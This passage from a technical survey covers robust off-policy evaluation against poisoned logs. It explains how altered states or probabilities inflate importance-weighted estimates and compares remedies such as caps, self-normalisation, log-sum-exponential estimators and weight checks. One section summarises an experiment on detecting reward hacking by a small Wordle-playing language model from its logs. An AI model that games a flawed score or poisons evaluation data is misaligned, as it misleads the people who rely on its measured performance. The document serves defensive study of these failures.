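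Most other recent work on corrupted logs is about learning a policy, not evaluating a given one. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alters between 1% and 20% of the data and measures how badly the learned policy performs. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives guarantees for learning from corrupted data, with an error term that grows with the square root of the corrupted share and does not shrink as the log grows. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) allows for corruption in both states and rewards, and uses averages that leave out extreme values.

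*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) studies policy evaluation, but its attacker alters only the rewards, so the behaviour probabilities do not change. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the attacker change rewards and next states but assumes, for technical simplicity, that each record's current state and action are intact. By contrast, the attack by Lobo and colleagues changes the recorded states.

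## What limits the damage

Researchers designed most remedies for large weights to handle bad luck, where a genuine log happens to contain too many or too few rare trajectories. A remedy that works well against chance may do little against someone who alters the log, because that person can look up the returns first and then choose which trajectories get large weights.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

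Weighted importance sampling (WIS) always gives an estimate between the smallest and the largest logged return, but it can land anywhere in that range. If altered trajectories hold a share s of the total weight, then

WIS = s × (their average return) + (1 − s) × (average return of the rest)

where both averages are weighted. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, an attacker who moves half the total weight onto survivors guarantees an estimate of at least 50%.

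In the poisoning experiments, the WIS estimate hardly changed in four of the five tasks. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalisation reduces the importance of each data point, especially when rewards are spread evenly over the trajectory. The first part is doubtful, because dividing all the weights by the same sum leaves their proportions unchanged. A trajectory with 98% of the total weight still has 98%. The second part is more convincing, because it hardly matters which trajectories hold the weight if their returns are similar. Estimates from a hospital log in which the only reward is for survival lack this protection, since every return is either the highest or the lowest possible.

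For single decisions, the self-normalised estimator has a guarantee against chance errors. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, use it to construct a lower confidence limit for a policy's value. In their tests on synthetic and real data, this limit was tighter than those of the main competing methods. The guarantee holds only if the records are random draws, so it doesn't cover records that an attacker has picked and altered.

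### Capping the trajectory weight

A cap on the product of the step ratios limits what any one trajectory can contribute. Suppose a log has 1,000 trajectories, the cap is 100, and an attacker pushes 50 trajectories to the cap while the other 950 have weights averaging 1. If every return is 1, ordinary importance sampling (IS) gives

IS = (50 × 100 + 950 × 1) / 1,000 = 5.95

With the cap, the estimate is about six times too high. Without it, three steps at a floor of 0.01 in each of the 50 trajectories would inflate the estimate by a factor of about 50,000. The cap therefore removes most of the error, but the estimate is still too high to be useful.

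The 50 trajectories also hold 84% (5,000/5,950) of the total weight. WIS still gives 1 here because all returns are equal. If instead all 50 of these patients had survived and half of the others had, WIS would estimate survival at 92%, although 52.5% of the patients in the log survived.

This attack requires few errors in the fitted probabilities. With a deterministic evaluation policy, a single step whose fitted probability is at the floor is enough to bring a trajectory's weight to the cap. If each trajectory has 30 steps, bringing 50 of 1,000 trajectories to the cap takes errors at 50 of the 30,000 steps.

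If a fraction f of the trajectories have weights at the cap M and the rest have an average weight of 1, the average weight overall is 1 − f + fM. The table shows how the damage depends on the cap.

| Cap | Share of trajectories at the cap | IS estimate (true value 1) | Their share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5.95 | 84% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.99 | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.45 | 34% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 9% |
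| 2.14 | 5% | 1.06 | 10% |

The last row caps weights at the largest correct weight in the tumour simulation, which protects the estimate without changing any correct weight there. This works only because the two policies nearly always agree. Where correct weights reach the hundreds, such a low cap would remove most of the policy's value from the estimate.

No cap helps against an attacker who makes the weights vanish, as probably happened in the Gridworld task.

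### Averages that tolerate bad values

Some averages stay accurate when a small share of the values is wrong. The median of means divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the results, so a few absurd values distort only a few of the group averages. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) uses it for off-policy evaluation when rewards are occasionally extreme. A trimmed mean limits the influence of the largest and smallest values. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* uses a version of this for data in which each value is independently corrupted with a fixed probability.

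An attacker who alters 5% of the steps may slightly corrupt all of the weighted returns, because the weights depend on behaviour probabilities fitted to the altered data. Trimming cannot remove this corruption, since it affects every return.

The other obstacle exists even in an accurate log, because rare trajectories with huge weights may carry most of the policy's value. In the earlier example, the step ratios are 1.6 and 0.4 over 20 steps, and every return is 1. If the analyst divides a very large log into groups of 100 trajectories, more than half of the groups contain none of the trajectories that carry most of the weight, so the median of the group averages is about 0.6, although the true value is 1.

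Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, come closest to a proof of robustness for importance weighting. Their estimator replaces the average of the weighted rewards zᵢ = wᵢrᵢ by

LSE = (1/λ) × log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(λzᵢ) ), with λ < 0

Because λ is negative, exp(λz) is practically zero when z is very large, so increasing z further has almost no effect. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average.

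Behnamnia and colleagues study single decisions, but the formula also works with weighted returns. In the attack on 50 trajectories, λ = −0.1 gives 1.51 instead of 5.95. The result would still be 1.51 if each altered weight were a million, so the estimator needs no cap. But in the unaltered 20-step example, the same λ gives about 0.35 instead of 1, even with unlimited data. Like any method that uses only the size of the weighted returns, the formula can't distinguish an altered large weight from a real one.

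Their theorem gives an upper bound on *regret*, which is how much worse the selected policy is than the best one available. The bound applies when the reward distribution has shifted, and one of its terms is proportional to the size of the shift divided by λ². A more negative λ reduces this term but increases the error on clean data. The theorem covers altered rewards, whereas Lobo and colleagues altered states.

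Simpler remedies worked poorly in one of their simulations, where the rewards had such a heavy tail that the weighted rewards had infinite variance. With 1,000 records and a true value of about 5.9, the self-normalised estimator and an estimator with capped weights both had a root-mean-square error of about 11.6, compared with 0.8 for LSE. Limiting the weights did not help because the extreme values came from the rewards, and the weights were below 1 where the rewards were largest.

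*Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also protects against extreme rewards, but it does so by training a value model with a smoothed Huber loss instead of squared error. This loss grows only linearly for large errors, so a single extreme reward cannot dominate the fit.

Some damage is unavoidable whatever the method. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) considers an attacker who may change a share ε of the data. For any learning algorithm, there is a problem in which it fails, with probability at least 1/4, to find a policy within

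ε / (2(1 − γ))

of the best one, even with infinite data. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.99, this is 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The reason is that the attacker can make data from one environment look like data from another. The same reasoning applies to evaluation, because an analyst who cannot tell two environments apart must give the same estimate for both.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a similar limit for learning from a fixed log in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, even if the attacker changes only rewards. They also give algorithms that nearly reach it. However, they prove that if the log does not cover all relevant actions, no method can adapt to an unknown share of corrupt data, so the learner has to know that share, which few analysts would.

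No estimator with proven robustness against altered states and fitted behaviour probabilities seems to have appeared by October 2026.

### Recorded probabilities and deliberate exploration

Using recorded behaviour probabilities blocks the attack through the fitted model, but not the one through the numerator. The recorded probabilities also need protection, because they are entries in the log. An attacker who can edit them could change 0.5 to 0.001, which is easier than misleading a logistic regression. One safeguard is to keep a copy of the program that made the decisions, so the analyst can recompute each probability from the recorded state and compare it with the logged value.

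In the tumour simulation, this check would expose the attack on the numerator, because the log lists a probability of 0.025 for the unrecommended action, while the program assigns it 0.975 in the altered state. A hospital can't run this check on its clinicians' decisions because it has no such program for them.

Even automated systems may lack correct records of their probabilities. In *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, Yu-Xiang Wang lists missing probabilities among the practical problems of learning from logs. He also mentions human operators who overrule the system, in which case the recorded probability belongs to a choice that the system proposed but nobody carried out.

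Operators can also keep true probabilities away from zero by adding *exploration*, which means choosing uniformly at random in a fixed share ε of cases. With |A| actions, every action then has a probability of at least ε/|A|. Dividing by these probabilities causes no bias because the system actually used them to choose actions, unlike probabilities that an analyst raises to a floor afterwards.

With two treatments and ε = 10% exploration, no behaviour probability is below 0.05 and no step ratio exceeds 20. With 25 dose combinations, the minimum probability is 0.004 and the ratio can reach 250. The product of the ratios can still grow large over several steps, since three ratios of 20 give a weight of 8,000. Exploration also means making some decisions at random. A website can accept that, but a hospital could do it only where doctors consider the options equally reasonable.

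### Ratios of state frequencies

If the state is Markov, an estimator can avoid the product of step ratios by using how often each policy visits each state. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* weights each logged step by

(how often π visits s / how often b visits s) × π(a|s)/b(a|s)

This weight contains a single step ratio, however long the trajectory is.

The paper illustrates the gain with states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the evaluation policy moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Each policy visits all states equally often in the long run, so the state ratio is 1. If that probability is 80%, the weight is either 4 or 0.25, and its second moment is 3.25 at every step. The second moment of a trajectory weight over 20 steps would be 3.25²⁰, or about 17 billion.

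In most problems, the analyst has to estimate the state ratio without any data from the evaluation policy. The method uses the fact that long-run visits must balance. Write v(s) for the state ratio and ρ for the step ratio. Then for every state s′,

average of v(s) × ρ, over logged steps that lead to s′ = v(s′)

When states are continuous, only one logged step may lead to a given state, so the analyst can't calculate this average separately for each state. The method instead multiplies the difference v(s) × ρ − v(s′) by a test function of s′ and averages over the log. It repeatedly searches for the test function that gives the largest violation and adjusts v to reduce it. With unlimited data, the largest remaining violation bounds the error of the value estimate if the test functions include the policy's true value function.

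In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, the method performed almost as well as running the evaluation policy. It improved with longer trajectories, while importance sampling got worse. The test was fairly favourable because both policies came from the same training run, after 950 and 1,000 rounds.

Later work found the ratios harder to estimate in larger problems. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2021), existing marginalized methods did worse than ordinary deep reinforcement learning on high-dimensional tasks. Pavse and Hanna (2022), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, note that the state ratios can also have high variance. They reduce this variance by mapping detailed states to simpler ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes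 methods that learn the ratios together with value functions, but these methods require assumptions of their own.

A floor of 0.01 is much more effective here than when step ratios are multiplied across a trajectory, because each weight contains only one step ratio, which the floor limits to 100 however long the trajectory is. The floor doesn't limit the state ratio, which an attacker could distort by altering recorded states, since each one is both the destination of one step and the start of the next. Lobo and colleagues did not attack a method of this kind, so its robustness is unknown.

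### Replacing large weights with a model

Yu-Xiang Wang's talk also gives a theoretical reason for using a model. If the contexts are varied enough and the analyst knows only limits on the size and variance of the rewards, no estimator can have a much smaller worst-case error on a large log than ordinary importance sampling. This result applies to single decisions. To do much better, an analyst needs more information about the rewards, such as a reasonably accurate model.

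The doubly robust (DR) estimator uses such a model but keeps the weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that it therefore still has high variance when the policies differ greatly. Several methods use the model in place of part of the weighted data.

Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, do this when training agents for video games and simulated robots. Their method, ACER, caps the step ratio at c and uses the model for the part that the cap removes. Applied to the value of a single decision, the idea is

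value = average of min(ρ, c) × r under b + average of max(0, 1 − c/ρ) × Q̂ under π

The estimator adds two averages. The first comes from the log. The second covers the actions that the evaluation policy would take, so it needs the model's predictions but no logged rewards. The multiplier in the second average is always below 1. If the model is right, the sum is unbiased for any cap on the importance weights.

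Suppose the required treatment has a behaviour probability of 0.001, so its ratio is 1,000, and the cap c is 100. The log supplies a tenth of the estimate and the model supplies the rest. If 80% of patients given the treatment survive but the model predicts 50%, the estimate averages 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53%. A DR estimator with the same cap has the same average.

*Switch*, the method in Yu-Xiang Wang's talk, uses importance sampling or DR for actions whose ratio is at most τ and only the model for the others. In the example, it would estimate 50%. Its bias is the model's average error on the actions above τ, multiplied by how often the evaluation policy takes them. If the policy takes such actions 5% of the time and the model's average error on them is 30 points, the bias is 1.5 points. With a model that always predicts zero, Switch is the same as trimming.

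*Doubly robust shrinkage* changes the weights smoothly. One version, whose formula Behnamnia and colleagues give for an estimator without a reward model, replaces w by

τw / (w² + τ)

With τ = 10,000, a weight of 1 stays close to 1, a weight of 100 becomes 50, and a weight of a million becomes 0.01. An attacker who inflates a weight far beyond 100 therefore makes the trajectory count for less. Giving 50 trajectories a weight of exactly 100 would still raise the average weight to about 3.45. In the doubly robust form, the reduced weights multiply the model's errors, so the model determines most of the estimate wherever the original weights were extreme.

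These methods help when the model is more reliable than the weights, but altered data can make the model the less reliable of the two. An attacker who knows that the analyst relies on a model will target it. In the HIV task, the two estimators that fit a model of returns had the largest errors.

### Warning signs in the weights

An analyst can check the weights for problems before trusting an estimate. The table shows four logs of 1,000 trajectories each, with the effective sample size (ESS) given as a percentage of the log.

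| Weights | Average weight | ESS | Largest single share | Share of the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 50 at 100, the rest at 1 | 5.95 | 7% | 1.7% | 84% |
| 50 at 10, the rest at 0.526 | 1 | 19% | 1.0% | 50% |
| All equal to 800 | 800 | 100% | 0.1% | 5% |

The second row shows the attack described above. No trajectory has more than 1.7% of the weight, so the largest share looks harmless. Checking the largest share would reveal one dominant trajectory, but not a group of 50 that dominates together.

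The average weight is more informative, because 5.95 suggests that some fitted probabilities are too low. The cap also makes this check more reliable. Without a cap, the probability that non-negative weights with an expected value of 1 average 5.95 or more by chance could be as high as 17%. With a cap of 100 and 1,000 trajectories, Chebyshev's inequality lowers that limit to about 0.4%.

The average weight doesn't reveal the problem in the third row, because 50 weights increase, the others decrease, and the changes cancel. A genuine log can have exactly the same weights, so this row doesn't prove that anyone has altered the data. In the last row, the fitted probabilities are too low in every trajectory, yet the ESS is perfect. The same thing happened in the benchmark, where the worst probability estimates produced the most reassuring ESS values. The IS estimate in this row is 800 times too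 high, while the WIS estimate is unaffected.

Another check is to repeat the estimate with several floors, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose each weight of 100 in the second row came from a single step at the floor of 0.01. Raising the floor to 0.1 would reduce those weights to 10 and the IS estimate from 5.95 to 1.45. Such a drop shows that the result depends on very small probabilities, but genuinely rare actions can also cause it.

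A stable result can still be inaccurate, because none of these floors corrects a fitted probability that is too low but above all of them, such as 0.78 when the true probability is 0.975.

### Can the alarms identify a bad policy?

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, tested whether such warnings can reveal *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a higher score on a flawed measure while getting worse at the real task. The experiment trained a small language model to play Wordle, a word-guessing game, with 156 possible words. The flawed score gave too much credit for letters in the wrong position, while true performance meant solving games quickly.

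The log held 2,000 games. The behaviour policy chose a random word 15% of the time, so every word had a probability of at least about 0.001. The author knew all the probabilities exactly, and treated an estimate as unreliable if the ESS was below 5% of the log. The table compares estimates of the flawed score with its actual value. The last column shows how often each policy chose words that the behaviour policy picked almost only when choosing at random.

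| Policy | Actual score | WIS estimate | ESS | Largest weight | Exploration-only words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397–0.413 | 64% | 7 | 5% |
| Worse player | 0.355 | 0.365 | 12% | 42 | 12% |
| Better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% | 169 | 1% |
| Hacking, mild | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0% | 2,041 | 16% |
| Hacking, solves more games | 0.524 | 0.507 | 0% | 64 | 15% |
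| Hacking, severe | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% | 223 | 15% |

The ESS fell below the alarm threshold for all three hacking policies and for the better player, but not for the worse player, whose estimate was accurate. The ESS was a reasonably good test of whether the log supports an estimate, though it does not distinguish good policies from bad ones. Some estimates below the threshold were also correct, so a low ESS means that an estimate lacks support, not that it is wrong.

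The author then compared one hacking policy with a harmless policy whose weights had a similar variance. Several of six diagnostics separated the two. The author had required in advance that a diagnostic track the gap between the flawed score and true performance clearly more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights, and none did. The ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 against a required 0.50, but the estimate of the gap came from the same unreliable weights.

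The last column of the table looks more promising, since the harmless policies are all at 5% or below. But another policy had 12%, the same as the worse player, even though repeated tests found practically no change in its true performance. The experiment also used only one random seed, one flawed score, and hacking policies built by imitation, because seven attempts to produce them through ordinary training had failed. It did not involve altered logs, and there seems to be no comparable test of these alarms against poisoned data.

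### Remedies and failures

The table sets each remedy against the three kinds of failure.

| Remedy | Rare large weights in an honest log | Wrong fitted probabilities | Altered states | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalisation | Keeps the estimate in range | Cancels errors common to all trajectories | A few trajectories can still decide the estimate | Bias in small logs |
| Cap on the trajectory weight | Limits each contribution | Limits inflation | Limits inflation, but not vanishing weights | Bias that more data does not remove |
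| Log-sum-exponential estimator | Limits very large values | Limits inflation | No proof; the theorem covers altered rewards | Loses value carried by rare trajectories |
| Recorded probabilities | No effect | Removes the problem if the records are correct | Blocks the attack on the fit, but not on the numerator | Needs secure records from the start |
| Exploration when logging | Limits each step ratio, but not the product | Makes rare actions easier to estimate | Little protection | Some decisions are random |
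| State-frequency ratios | Avoid the product | Errors do not multiply over steps | Untested | Need a Markov state and a good estimate of the ratio |
| Truncation with a model | Limits the weights | Limits inflation | The attacker can target the model | Bias if the model is wrong |
| Checks on the weights | Often reveal poor support | The average weight can reveal inflation | Miss attacks that keep the weights plausible | Cannot correct the estimate |
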